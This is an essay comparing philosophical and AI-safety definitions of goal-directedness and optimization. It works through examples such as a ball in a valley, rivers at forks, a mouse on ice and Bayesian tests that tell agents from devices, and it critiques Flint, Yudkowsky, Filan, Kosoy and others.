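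Babcock and McShea argue that without a gradient a bacterium has no direction, however elaborate its chemistry. That is true, but Adler's random swimmers had no direction even with a gradient. A reading at a single point does not show which way the concentration rises. The cell finds out by comparing the current concentration with its record of a few seconds earlier, so its guidance depends on the record as much as on the gradient. Babcock and McShea accept that the internal machinery is crucial, but their theory gives it no special role in determining what has a goal, even though this machinery distinguishes a bacterium from a particle that a gradient pulls along.

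As a result, the theory counts many non-living things as goal-directed. Babcock (2023), in *Teleology and function in non-living nature*, challenges the assumption that things like rocks and water obviously have no goals. He reports McShea's view that a ball in a bowl is goal-directed, though only barely, with gravity as its field. A falling rock is less goal-directed because it can hardly leave its path. A hurricane also qualifies. As a rule of thumb, Babcock says an entity is more goal-directed the more it can depart from its course and then return. By that rule, a stream should rank above a falling rock, because it continues toward the sea after boulders divert it.

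He thinks people deny that the ball has a goal mainly because they understand it so well. In his view, a law that predicted exactly how bacteria swim toward food would make them seem more mechanical without changing their behaviour. He is right about the behaviour, but familiarity is not the only reason to treat the two cases differently. Biologists already understand a great deal about how *E. coli* swims, and they have found receptors, a memory and a switch, none of which the ball has.

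Babcock and McShea also count rivers as fields. They describe a river carrying a beach ball downstream, and they treat a moving bus the same way, as something that directs its passengers forward. These examples make the theory harder to accept. A passenger who falls asleep will reach the last stop from any seat, even if someone jostles her on the way. Most people would say that the bus is taking her there, not that she is seeking it. Babcock and McShea could reply that she is only slightly goal-directed toward the last stop, but being carried does not seem to be a weak form of seeking.

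### Freedom to deviate

Babcock and McShea think that a goal requires the possibility of missing it. Most acorns feed squirrels instead of becoming oaks, and a lion that always caught its gazelle would not need to try. They call this possibility *freedom*, meaning movement that does not depend on a particular field. They distinguish three sources:

- *Lateral* freedom comes from collisions with things of a similar size, as when a grain of sand turns a bacterium around.
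- *Field-overlap* freedom comes from another field, such as a wind that blows the beach ball upstream.
- *Autonomous* freedom comes from inside the entity. A bacterium's tumbles are an example, because they send it off in directions that the gradient does not set.

None of this requires an exception to the laws of physics. A tumble can have a complete physical cause and still be independent of the gradient. Babcock and McShea admit that the first two kinds are not what most people mean by freedom, since a person who stumbles into a neighbour on a bus hasn't chosen to do so.

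On one account, a ball rolling down a funnel is goal-directed to some degree because it has some freedom to move sideways when bumps in the surface deflect it. If the ball drops through a tube barely wider than itself, it is no longer goal-directed because it has almost no room to deviate.

This conflicts with the scores, because a torpedo that runs straight to its target gets the highest scores for persistence and plasticity, but Babcock and McShea say that such a torpedo is not free, and they consider freedom essential to having a goal. The conflict disappears if freedom is a capacity to deviate and return, because a torpedo that meets no whales or currents still has that capacity. But Lee and McShea's formulas measure only a system's recorded behavior. To measure the capacity, an experimenter would have to push the system off course repeatedly and count how often it came back. The ball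 in the tube would then have no score for deviations, since nobody could push it aside, but the marble in the bowl would score as well as before.

### More or less of what?

Goal-directedness is plausibly a matter of degree. Systems can cope with more or fewer starting points and disturbances, and no particular number looks like a natural place to draw a line. Evolution also suggests a gradual change, since cats descend from single-celled organisms and it is hard to believe that a parent without goals ever had offspring with them. The degree can vary even within one individual. The person searching for heat had a persistence of 0.48 when he was 3 to 4 units away but only 0.09 at 8 to 9 units.

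Measurement can also come before understanding. People built useful thermometers long before they knew what heat was, and the readings helped them find out. Lee and McShea hope that measuring goal-directedness will help in the same way. They propose to set aside the search for necessary and sufficient conditions and study how goal-directedness varies between species, between circumstances and over the course of evolution. For example, one could ask whether a bird species with a larger brain migrates more persistently than a related one, without first deciding whether the marble is goal-directed.

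But early thermometers roughly matched what people could already feel, giving a higher reading for boiling water than for ice. Lee and McShea's measures rank a marble in syrup above a person looking for heat. If we accept that ranking, we need a reason to think it reflects goals and not just how direct a path is. Babcock does not accept it and puts the ball near the bottom. He says degrees of teleology follow the amount of persistence and plasticity, but he ranks the ball low because its range of behaviour is small and its motion takes few principles to explain. A system can have a lot of one of these quantities and little of another.

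A property can also come in degrees without everything having some amount of it. Walking speed varies, for example, but a rock does not walk at all. Bedau thinks that a woodpecker hunting for grubs differs in kind from a pendulum coming to rest. Someone who thinks goal-directedness comes in degrees can say that woodpeckers vary in how well they hunt without placing the pendulum on the same scale.

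Adler's mutants suggest a way to measure how much of the bacteria's bias comes from their guiding mechanism. An experimenter could compare persistence in normal bacteria and in mutants whose receptors no longer affect their flagella. If the normal bacteria scored 0.04 and the mutants scored 0, the guiding mechanism would account for all of the bias. The same test wouldn't work on the marble, because the slope both guides and moves it, so the method could rank only systems that have a separate guiding part.

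## The ball in a valley, with and without a robot

Lee and McShea measure how directly a system reaches its end state. In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint, who writes about risks from artificial intelligence, instead proposes a scale based on how much interference a system can cope with. He accepts that a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley belongs on this scale, though near the lower end.

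Flint calls the systems on this scale *optimizing systems*, meaning that they tend to move from any state in a broad basin of attraction to a much smaller set of end states, even when something disturbs them on the way. This definition is very close to the one based on plasticity and persistence. Flint reached it by asking what a computer program that solves an optimization problem has in common with a team of people building a house.

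Flint had two reasons for not starting from the idea of an agent. Eric Drexler had pointed out that engineers do not design the most economically important AI systems as agents. A program that finds faces in photographs, for example, has no plans. Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski had shown that a sharp line between an agent and its world causes confusion when the agent is made of the same stuff as the world and can change its own workings. Flint therefore considers a closed system that contains both whatever does the optimizing and whatever it acts on.

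Eliezer Yudkowsky had given a more practical reason in *Optimization* (2008). If a machine wipes out humanity, how powerfully it steered events matters, but whether it was really intelligent makes no difference to the victims. He preferred the phrase "optimization process" to "optimizer" partly because it also covers natural selection, and partly because producing something like a nuclear power plant takes a whole economy.

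### Overwriting the answer

Flint's first example is a short program that finds the square root of 2. It stores a current estimate *x* and measures how wrong the estimate is by

*f*(*x*) = (*x*² − 2)²

which is zero when *x*² = 2. At each step the program works out the slope of this function and moves a little way downhill:

new *x* = *x* − 0.001 × 4*x*(*x*² − 2)

If the estimate starts at 1, the slope is −4, so the next estimate is 1.004. The one after that is about 1.008, and the estimate rises slowly to 1.414. If somebody overwrites the estimate with 3 while the program is running, the slope there is 84, the next estimate is 2.916, and the estimate gradually returns to 1.414. Few programs could recover from a change like this. If somebody overwrote an important variable in a web server while it was answering a request, the server would probably crash or send the wrong page.

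Flint writes that the first estimate can be any number at all, but this isn't true of the program he prints:

| Estimate | After one step | Where it ends |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.004 | 1.414 |
| 3 | 2.916 | 1.414 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | −1.004 | −1.414 |
| 100 | −3,899 | nowhere, because it grows at every step |

If the first estimate is 0, the program stops immediately because the slope there is zero. If it is 100, the slope is so steep that the program overshoots by more each time. The program reliably reaches 1.414 only from estimates between slightly above 0 and about 15.9. This limit is consistent with the definition, which requires only that the basin be much larger than the set of end states, and Flint stresses that every basin has an edge.

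The builders work in a sealed chamber with food, beds, light, power, building materials, a blueprint and enough incentive to build. If nobody interferes, the chamber will eventually contain a house that matches the blueprint. If somebody removes some of the walls overnight, the builders put up new ones the next day. They cannot recover from everything, since an intruder who scrambled all the atoms in the chamber would leave no builders to do the repairs.

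In a sealed chamber, too, the power eventually runs out, the materials decay, and after a very long time only a uniform gas remains. Strictly speaking, no closed system keeps its house forever. Flint suggests either assuming an outside power supply or asking only what the system does up to some time *T*. Both fixes seem harmless, since we still say a thermostat controls a house's temperature even though the house will one day fall down.

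### Billiard balls and satellites

If somebody moves one billiard ball a few inches while several are bouncing around a table, the balls come to rest in a different arrangement, so Flint concludes that the table is not an optimizing system. A satellite isn't one either, because a small push puts it into a slightly different orbit and nothing brings it back. Later in the essay he gives a satellite as an example of a limit cycle, a loop that a system returns to after a disturbance. That must be a slip, because it contradicts his earlier point about the push.

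Flint's verdict on the billiard table depends on which end state we choose. He allows a set of end states to contain many arrangements. For example, a tree that loses a branch grows into a different shape, but he still counts it as reaching its end state when it is fully grown. The end state of the billiard table could likewise be any arrangement in which all the balls are still. There are vastly more ways for the balls to be moving than to be still, and they come to rest whichever ball we move, so with this end state the table satisfies the definition, as a dropped spoon did.

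In *Defining optimization*, the research group Dovetail describes an extreme version of the problem, in which someone could claim that whatever a system does, it was optimizing for exactly that result. The group doesn't consider this a serious threat, but it expects a good definition to explain what is wrong with the claim. Flint's definition rules out the most trivial cases, because a single result that changes with every nudge is not an end state, but it doesn't rule out "all the balls are still".

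### The robot and the barrier

A ball that starts anywhere in a valley ends up at the bottom, even if someone moves or pushes it on the way. A barrier across the slope stops it. Flint then adds an intelligent robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. When the ball reaches the barrier, the robot lifts it over.

In his view the two systems differ only in degree. The ball alone withstands a narrow range of disturbances, so it shows "a weak degree of optimization". The ball with the robot withstands a much wider range, and a continuous series of systems lies between them. A stream, which gets past many barriers, would rank above the ball on this scale.

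Other writers on AI risk also count the ball as an optimizing system. Alex Altair's *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023) uses things rolling into a crater as its example of a very simple optimizing system and a rocket that controls its own path as its example of a very complex one. Dovetail accepts such simple cases as "boring optimization" and considers agents more interesting.

Nagel and Bedau used the marble as a counterexample. Flint can say that the ball optimizes without contradicting them, because he is defining optimization and treats goal-directed agents as a smaller class within it, so the ball can optimize without having a goal. But this leaves open what an agent has that the ball lacks. Dovetail answers that agents, unlike the ball, are "trying" to bring about changes, but "trying" is the kind of word that a definition of goal-directedness has to explain.

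Flint calls the range of disturbances that a system withstands its *robustness*. This covers both how many kinds of disturbance the system can absorb and how large each can be. The robot can get the ball past a barrier that would stop the ball alone, but it also makes the system vulnerable in new ways. Flipping one bit in the robot's memory might disable it, which would do no harm in an open valley because the ball would roll down anyway. But if the flipped bit reversed a sign in the robot's code, the robot might carry the ball to the highest point instead of the lowest, which can't happen to the ball alone. Neither system's range of disturbances contains the other's, so the two can't be ranked on a single scale of robustness.

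The size of the disturbances also causes trouble. Measured by distance, a boulder at the bottom of a canyon is far more robust than a small robot that moves a ball around a table. The boulder rolls back after someone drags it a hundred metres up the side, but the robot fails if the ball drops to the floor.

Flint also measures *duality*, how far we can divide a system into a part that optimizes and a part that it acts on. A robot that moves a vase is highly dualistic. We can put the vase almost anywhere and the robot will still move it, but slight damage to the robot can stop it. A tree has very little duality. If someone cuts it down at the base, it can sprout a new trunk, and no single part is responsible for the growth. Flint considers whether the tree's DNA could be responsible, but rejects the idea because DNA does nothing without the rest of the cell and the tree, and because every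 cell has its own copy, so damage to a few copies hardly matters.

The separation of parts that could protect Nagel's theory from the marble counterexample is different from duality. A tree's roots can respond to damage in its branches even if neither the roots nor the branches control the whole tree. Duality also does little to distinguish living things from flowing water, since a river, like a tree, has no part that does the optimizing.

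### Sending a robot or a river somewhere else

Flint's remaining measure, *retargetability*, is more promising. A system is retargetable if a microscopic change would give it a different end state and leave it just as good at getting there. If an engineer changes a few numbers in the robot's memory, the robot will take the vase to another corner of the room and still deal with obstacles. A ball in a valley generally can't be redirected like this, because someone would have to reshape the valley. Flint places the tree in between, because someone would have to change the genetic code in all of its cells at once to make it grow leaves of another shape.

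A watershed is only an apparent counterexample, because a light gust there can move a raindrop from one basin of attraction to another but doesn't change where the basins lead. On the Continental Divide in the Rocky Mountains, two raindrops that land a few millimetres apart can run toward different oceans, and a gust may determine which way each one goes. All the other drops run where they would have run anyway, and once a drop is ten metres down the western slope, another gust makes no difference. The engineer, by contrast, can redirect the robot wherever the vase is.

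To state the difference in terms of basins, let *B*₁ and *B*₂ be the basins of two end states. A system is retargetable if a tiny change can move it from almost anywhere in *B*₁ into *B*₂. A raindrop on a mountain is not retargetable, because only the points along the ridge are a tiny step away from both basins. The robot's state includes the contents of its memory, so nearly every state in which it is taking the vase to one corner is a tiny step from a state in which it is taking the vase to another.

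A small change to the ground is a harder test than a small change to a drop. At Two Ocean Pass in Wyoming, a creek splits into one branch that runs toward the Pacific and another that runs toward the Atlantic. A few planks at the fork could send the whole creek toward one ocean, wherever upstream the water started. The planks are much larger than a memory cell but tiny compared with the creek and everything that drains into it, and they redirect the system, which the breath of wind did not.

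The robot still has many more possible end states than the creek. The creek has two, and most streams have no such fork. The robot can take the vase to any of thousands of places, and the engineer chooses one by changing the numbers in a few memory cells. So retargetability separates robots from rivers better than robustness does, because rivers flow around many obstacles but are usually hard to redirect.

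The torpedo example suggests why. Swapping two wires redirects the torpedo because its guidance is separate from its propulsion, whereas redirecting water on a hillside usually means moving a lot of earth.

But retargetability is not enough to give a system a goal. In some railway yards, wagons roll down a low hill, and switches in the track send each one into one of several dozen sidings. A weak electrical signal can change where a wagon ends up, but the wagon isn't seeking its siding. Retargetability may not be necessary for having a goal either, since an animal's goal could depend on so much of its body that no tiny change would replace it with another. Retargetability measures how easily someone could put a system to a different use, which is important for a powerful machine whether or not it has a goal.

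### Ten bits or none

Flint asks whether a system recovers from disturbances. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky instead asks how unlikely the result is. He starts with an order of preference that ranks all the possible outcomes. He then counts the outcomes that are at least as good as the actual one and compares them with the total:

bits = log₂(all outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good)

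Hitting a one-in-a-million target takes about 20 bits. If we divide the valley into 1,024 equally likely cells, each at a different height, and rank lower cells as better, a ball that ends in the lowest cell scores log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. The score is the same with or without the robot, because the formula depends only on where the ball ends up.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) describes a version that compares the result with what would have happened by default. If *p* is the default probability of doing at least as well, then

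bits = log₂(1/*p*)

Gravity takes the ball to the lowest cell anyway, so *p* is 1 and the unaided ball scores zero. In an open valley, the robot scores zero too. Suppose barriers would block the ball's path to the bottom from three quarters of its starting places, but the robot always gets it there. Then *p* is 1/4, and the robot scores 2 bits.

| | Every cell equally likely | Compared with gravity alone |
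|---|---|---|
| Ball in an open valley | 10 bits | 0 bits |
| Ball and robot in an open valley | 10 bits | 0 bits |
| Ball and robot with barriers | 10 bits | 2 bits |

The right-hand column is closer to what most people would expect, but it depends on treating gravity as part of the default and the robot as an addition. If the default is instead a valley without gravity, where the ball is equally likely to be in any cell, the unaided ball scores 10 bits again. One reader of the 2023 proposal said that finding the right default is "the entire problem". Whoever uses Lee and McShea's formula for persistence has to make the same choice.

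*Bridging Expected Utility Maximization and Optimization* (2022) discusses a related tension. A good optimizer is very likely to hit a narrow target, but if we measure narrowness by probability, a target the optimizer nearly always hits is not narrow. With the robot at work, the ball is almost certain to reach the lowest cell, so the robot would get almost no credit if the default included it.

Simple physics can also produce enormous scores. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay asked whether the principle of least action would count as infinitely intelligent. According to this principle, a moving body takes a path that, in simple cases, minimizes a quantity called the *action*. That path is one of infinitely many, so ranking paths by their action would give the body an infinite score in bits.

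In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky had included a condition that excludes most cases of this kind. He allows talk of optimization only where no better description makes it unnecessary. If a coin always comes up heads, we can simply say so without supposing that it wants to. *Optimization* gives the chess computer Deep Blue as the opposite case, because predicting that it will win is much easier than predicting its moves. The ball in a smooth valley fails the condition, since the rule that it rolls downhill predicts both its path and where it stops.

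As Yudkowsky acknowledges, this condition concerns what an observer knows. A sufficiently powerful mind could predict a human being as a set of moving parts, without mentioning goals. The condition is a sensible rule for deciding when to think about a system in terms of goals, but it doesn't tell us what it is to have a goal, because a cat would still hunt mice if a physicist learned to calculate its every movement.

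### The bottle cap and the Go master

Another definition says that a system optimizes for an outcome if the outcome is better achieved with the system than it would be if the system did not exist or its parts were randomly rearranged. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* (2024), Daniel Filan argues that this definition is both too broad and too narrow. He had already argued in 2018 that it was too broad, and his best-known example was a bottle cap. More water would get out of the bottle without the cap, so the definition implies that the cap is optimizing for water in the bottle.

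Flint's definition excludes the cap because the water starts inside the bottle and stays there, so the set of end states is no smaller than the basin of attraction. The cap also does nothing to bring back a water molecule that someone moves outside. Flint compares the bottle to a rock on a beach, which holds together but isn't moving toward anything. This answer is convincing because plasticity requires a system to reach its end state from outside it.

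Filan also asked about a man's liver, which isn't optimizing for his income even though he would earn less if it failed. Flint replies that the man and the economy around him form an optimizing system, and that asking whether the liver is the optimizer is like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. But Flint shouldn't dismiss the question, since he does say which part of the ball-and-robot system does the optimizing. His idea of retargetability suggests a better answer. A small change to the man's brain could make him pursue something other than money, whereas a change to his liver would mostly make him ill.

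Filan's later case, adapted from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's argument about moral responsibility, shows that the definition is also too narrow. In Filan's telling, Alice decides to shoot Bob and does. Without her knowledge, a neuroscientist has put a chip in her brain that would have forced her to shoot if she had decided against it. She seems responsible for the shooting even though she couldn't have avoided it.

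In the version for optimizers, Filan is playing Go and choosing moves that make him more likely to win. He doesn't know that Shin Jinseo, one of the world's best players, is standing behind him and will take over if he plays badly or disappears. Removing Filan would therefore improve his side's chances. According to the definition, he isn't optimizing to win, although he plainly is.

The robot in the open valley is in much the same position. It is ready to help, but gravity gets the ball to the bottom without it, so removing the robot would change nothing. The robot also scores zero bits compared with gravity alone. But a robot watching for barriers still differs from one with a flat battery, even when there are no barriers.

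Filan thinks Flint's definition handles the Go case correctly, though perhaps only if his opponent is weaker than he is. If someone rearranged a few stones, he would look for a way to win from the new position. But the definition works here only if we leave Shin out of the system. With Shin included, the system would tend toward a win even if Filan played at random, because Shin would take over. Flint's definition applies to whole systems, so we can't use it to credit Filan until we decide where the system ends. One could instead use a causal test of agency, which checks whether Filan would choose different moves if his moves had different consequences.

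A reader of Filan's post doubted the example. If Filan wanted only for his side to win, then failing to let Shin play was a mistake, and perhaps his real goal was to win by himself or to have fun. The reader also saw a problem with this reply when people are misinformed. He imagined a woman who likes paintings and has excellent evidence that pressing a button creates them, when in fact it destroys them. If we judged by results, we would say her goal was to destroy paintings. Her goal, like that of the cat at the empty mousehole, can't be inferred from how often she succeeds.

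### Steering in an unfamiliar valley

In a review of Flint's essay, Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of agents, finds his perspective useful but not especially new. She points out that his definition describes what mathematicians call an *attractor*, a set of states toward which a system moves from a wide range of starting conditions. Flint had said this himself, and it makes the essay less original without making it wrong.

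Kosoy also argues that the part of the definition about disturbances is redundant, since a system that stays in its basin still reaches the same end states. Flint counts everything in the closed system as part of its state, including any barrier in the valley, so lasting obstacles such as James's card are not the exception they seem to be. A ball stuck behind a barrier is outside the basin, and the robot makes the basin larger. So Kosoy is right, and robustness depends only on the size and shape of a basin, which is why a large canyon can score so well.

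Kosoy's main criticism is that the definition leaves out learning. She says an agent can steer many different worlds toward an outcome without knowing in advance which one it is in, and she sums up agency as optimization plus learning. Suppose the robot is in a valley it has no map of, with a wall somewhere in it. A robot that repeats a stored list of movements will succeed only if the wall is where the programmer expected it. A robot that can learn finds the wall by running into it, then takes the ball another way.

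Success in many environments can't be the whole difference between a ball and a robot, because a ball also rolls, without a map, to a low point in any valley. But the ball can't improve. If it rolls into a pit halfway down the slope, it will do so again from the same starting place, whereas a learning robot would remember the pit. Kosoy's requirement thus brings back Tolman's "docility", with the same drawback. Along with the ball and the stream, it excludes the torpedo and Flint's square-root program, neither of which gets better with practice.

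Kosoy has a reason to accept this drawback, as she wants to identify the risks specific to AI. She argues that if we ignored learning and spoke only of the risks of optimization, we would have to include pandemics, runaway global warming and the collapse of the vacuum in a particle accelerator, which each need a very different solution. She also thinks an agent's outcomes should have degrees of value, whereas in Flint's definition a state either belongs to the set of end states or doesn't.

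Kosoy presses Flint hardest on the systems that are supposed to lie between the ball and the agent. Flint claims that some AI systems optimize without being goal-directed agents, but the example he gives of such an optimizer is a tree. Kosoy asks for an example that is an AI system and objects that he never explains what distinguishes an agent from other optimizing systems.

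## The mouse, the cheese and the test of changed consequences

An agent may differ from a ball in what it would do if its actions had different effects. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents, roughly, as systems that would change how they act if their actions influenced the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers cared more about cost. A rock that happens to be the right size can block a pipe effectively, but it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider.

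### A mouse on ice

Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. There is cheese on the right-hand square with probability *q* = 0.9, and otherwise on the left-hand one. The mouse chooses a side without knowing where the cheese is this time. The floor is icy, so the mouse lands on the side it chose with probability *p* = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

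*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.7

and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.3. The best choice depends on both the ice and the cheese:

| Situation | *p* | *q* | Chance if it chooses right | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.7 | right |
| Cheese usually on the left | 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.3 | left |
| Ice usually reverses the move | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.3 | left |
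| Both changes | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.7 | right |

The mouse can adapt to a change only if it can find out about it. Kenton and colleagues therefore imagine putting the mouse on the ice repeatedly and looking at its choices once it has finished learning.

They also distinguish what happens on one occasion from the rule behind it, which they call a *mechanism*. Where the mouse lands today is an event, and the slipperiness *p* belongs to the mechanism behind it. The mouse's habit of choosing right is a mechanism too, and the test finds out what this habit responds to:

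1. Change one mechanism at a time, hold the others fixed, and see whether the habit changes. The mouse's habit changes when the experimenter moves the cheese, and also when she alters the ice.
2. For each thing that the habit responds to, break its link with whatever comes after it. If the mouse gets cheese equally often wherever it lands, it stops adapting to the ice, so its position was only a means. Getting the cheese has no further effect in the model, so there is no link to break.
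3. Break the link between the mouse's choice and what follows, for example by carrying the mouse to a random square whatever it chooses. It should now stop adapting to where the cheese is. If its habit still changed, the cheese would be affecting it in some other way, and not through what its choices lead to.

If a choice passes all three steps, the test classifies it as a decision and the cheese as its goal. A record of the mouse's movements could not show whether the goal was the cheese or the square it lies on, because the mouse reaches both at once. The test also doesn't require success, so this mouse can pass even though it misses the cheese three times in ten.

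Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure finds the right decisions and goals, but only under certain assumptions. The experimenter must be able to alter every mechanism, and agents must always respond in the best possible way, which real mice don't. They also assume that only decisions show the pattern of responses used in the test. This amounts to assuming that no natural process will pass, so we have to check the river separately.

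### The river at a fork

Suppose a river reaches a fork. The left branch is steeper and leads to the sea, while the right branch leads to a closed basin where the water evaporates. The river goes left. Engineers then reroute the channels far downstream, without changing the ground near the fork, so that the left branch leads to the basin and the right branch leads to the sea. The river keeps going left, no matter how much of its water evaporates.

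If the engineers dig at the fork and make the right branch steeper, the river goes right, but it still follows the rule of taking the steeper branch. Kenton and colleagues give a similar example of a fixed mechanism, the physical law that relates altitude to air temperature, which is the same in every country even though altitudes vary. By this description the river makes no decisions.

A dam makes the case harder. If someone dams the left branch, water backs up to the fork and runs down the right branch instead. Suppose we record only which branch the river takes and whether that branch lets water through freely. A change downstream has changed the river's course, so the river passes the first step. It passes the second because letting water through has no further effect in this model. For the third, we make the choice of branch irrelevant by opening both branches or damming both. The river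 goes left in either case, provided the left dam is slightly lower when both are dammed, so it passes this step too. By this test, the river would be an agent whose goal is to get through.

We can avoid this result by also recording the water level each hour. Water at a given level always runs out where the bank is lower than its surface, and the dam changes the level but not this rule. But if we also recorded the state of the mouse's memory after every trial, a fixed rule of brain chemistry might determine its next move from that state, and the mouse would no longer count as an agent. The test therefore separates the mouse from the water only if we treat the mouse's learning as a change of rule and the rising water as a change of circumstances.

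Kenton and colleagues accept that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on which variables the model includes, and that the model's level of detail may affect whether the test finds an agent. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, object that the test doesn't define what makes a variable a mechanism. They show that it finds an agent in the story of the mouse and cheese only when someone has labelled the mechanisms.

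A defender could reply that the river responds to only some of the changes that matter. A dam and a pair of crossed channels can both stop the river from reaching the sea, but it adapts only to the dam, because only the dam makes water back up to the fork. An agent that wanted to reach the sea would adapt to both, if it could learn about them. This is a good reason to deny that the sea is the river's goal, but it doesn't rule out the more modest goal of getting past the nearest dam.

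### The thermostat and its makers

Suppose a thermostat is set to 20°C in a room at 18°C, and someone alters the heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat switches the heater on and leaves it on as the room gets colder. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat by itself is not an agent. But its designers would have wired it the other way if they had known about the altered heater, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent.

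They apply the same test to reinforcement learning, which trains a computer program by rewarding it. The training process passes because it would produce a different program if actions had different effects. The finished program usually doesn't pass, because nothing in it changes after training.

The torpedo, like the thermostat, fails the test. If someone reverses its rudder, it turns away from the ship and never corrects the mistake, although its engineers would. Adler's mutant bacteria, which swam toward a sugar they couldn't use, come close to a real experiment of this kind. Natural selection might remove the habit over many generations, so a lineage of bacteria could pass the test even if no single bacterium does.

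A natural river fails the test even if we count its history, because erosion deepens a channel whether or not it leads to the sea. A canal considered together with its engineers passes.

But this way of including the thermostat is too permissive. A plumber who picks a rock to block a pipe would pick a bigger rock for a wider pipe, so the rock also passes the test if we count how it was selected. Few people would say that the rock has a goal. The plumber does all the adapting, and the thermostat's designers may be doing all of it too. If we leave the designers out, the test excludes many of the machines that Rosenblueth and Nagel wanted to include, much as a requirement to learn does.

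### Dennett's stances

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we can explain the same system's behaviour in different ways. From the *physical stance*, we predict what it will do from the laws of physics and what it is made of. From the *intentional stance*, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will do whatever best serves its wants. In his view, we are justified in crediting a system with goals when doing so helps us predict its behaviour.

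The obvious objection to Dennett's account is that it fits everything. We could say that a stone wants to reach the ground and correctly predict that it will fall. The reply on Dennett's behalf is that we should attribute a goal only when doing so predicts behaviour better than a physical description does. The stone fails this test in *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018). A thrown stone follows a parabola. Newton's laws predict that shape directly, but a wish to reach the ground doesn't explain it.

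Orseau and colleagues treat the thermostat as a borderline case because the mechanical description, "if the room is too cold, start heating", is about as simple as the goal description, "keep the room near the chosen temperature". The network that chose moves for the Go program AlphaGo is a much clearer case of goal-directedness. A mechanical description of it would be a huge list of numbers, but someone who knows that it is trying to win can already predict a good deal about how it will play.

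This answer makes having a goal depend both on what the system is like and on what else the observer could use to make predictions. Orseau and colleagues accept this, and call their definition of agency relative.

### Agent or device?

Their method makes Dennett's comparison numerical. A "device" reacts to its situation according to a fixed table, while an "agent" does what best serves some goal, apart from occasional errors. They give the two explanations equal weight at the start, then use Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence:

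P(agent, given the behaviour) = *A* / (*A* + *D*)

where *A* is the probability that the agent explanation gave to the observed behaviour, and *D* is the probability that the device explanation gave to it.

They applied this to a triangle that moved around a simulated grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device explanation covered every table that determines the next move from the last move and what lies in front of the triangle, about 10¹⁴ tables without errors. The agent explanation covered the goal of reaching each balloon. The odds in the table follow from the probabilities they report.

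| Path | Better explanation | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| 25 steps in circles | device | over 200 million to 1 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | agent | 940 to 1 |
| 66 steps to the blue balloon, where 36 would do | agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| 100 random steps | device | 12 to 1 |

The wandering path to the blue balloon is stronger evidence of a goal than the perfect path to the magenta one, because the blue balloon was hard to reach and a longer path contains more steps to explain. Both explanations predicted the random path poorly, so classifying it as a "device" means only that the agent explanation did even worse. A triangle that turned whenever it met a wall was also classified as a device, although one could say it wanted to avoid walls.

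The result depends on which agents the observer considers. One path led toward a balloon, then turned back and went to another balloon. A device explained this path much better than any agent with a single fixed goal, but an agent that could change its goal explained it much better still.

### A river by the numbers

To try this on water, suppose there are forks on ten different hillsides, each with one branch leading to the sea and the other to a closed basin. The water always takes the steeper branch, which leads to the sea at seven of the forks. The device explanation is that water takes the steeper branch, and the agent explanation is that it heads for the sea.

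Let each explanation fail at some unknown rate *e*. The device explanation is right ten times out of ten, so it gives these results a probability of (1 − *e*)¹⁰. The agent explanation is right seven times and wrong three times, so it gives them (1 − *e*)⁷*e*³. Orseau and colleagues average over all values of *e* from 0 to 1. Here the averages are *D* = 1/11 and *A* = 1/1,320, so

P(agent) = (1/1,320) / (1/11 + 1/1,320) = 1/121

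or about 0.8%. If the steeper branch had led to the sea at all ten forks, the explanations would have predicted equally well and the probability would have stayed at 50%. An observer needs forks where going downhill and going to the sea come apart.

We could also rescue the agent explanation by changing the goal. Saying that water wants to get lower as quickly as it can at each fork makes exactly the same predictions as the slope rule, so the probability returns to 50%. Dennett's requirement still excludes this goal, because it predicts no better than the slope rule. With Bayes' rule, we need some further reason to prefer one explanation. Orseau and colleagues describe a rule that halves an explanation's starting weight for every extra bit needed to state it. The simpler explanation then becomes more probable, although which one is simpler depends partly on the language used to state them.

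### How well a goal predicts

MacDermott and colleagues also start from Dennett, but they compare a goal with pure chance instead of with a physical explanation. In their version of the mouse, the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, and the mouse can see which. A *utility function* gives each outcome a number, here +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. They then ask how a mouse with this goal would behave if it were otherwise as random as possible. It would choose each option *d* with a probability proportional to

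e^(*βU*(*d*))

where *U*(*d*) is the utility of the option and *β* measures how reliably the mouse pursues its goal. With *β* = 0 the mouse tosses a coin. With *β* = ln 2 the weights are 2 and ½, so it goes to the cheese 2/2.5 = 80% of the time.

The score measures how much better the most accurate of these models predicts the mouse than a coin toss does. For a choice between two options, if the mouse goes to the cheese in a share *a* of the trials, the score is

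ln 2 + *a* ln *a* + (1 − *a*) ln(1 − *a*)

A mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that always goes there scores the maximum of 0.69. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because a negative *β* predicts its behaviour equally well.

The same formula applies to the ten forks, with the sea in place of the cheese:

| Forks where the steeper branch leads to the sea | Probability of an agent | Score per fork |
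|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 7 of 10 | 0.8% | 0.08 |
| 5 of 10 | 0.4% | 0 |

In the top row, the river scores as high as the perfect mouse. The measure leaves out the physical explanation, so it can't exclude the stone the way Dennett does. The bottom row shows a possible remedy. If the experimenter decides at random which branch leads to the sea, the river's score falls to zero, while the mouse still finds the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues suggest a similar approach for future work. To separate real goals from ones that fit by coincidence, they would look at how a system behaves when someone changes its circumstances, as Kenton's test does.

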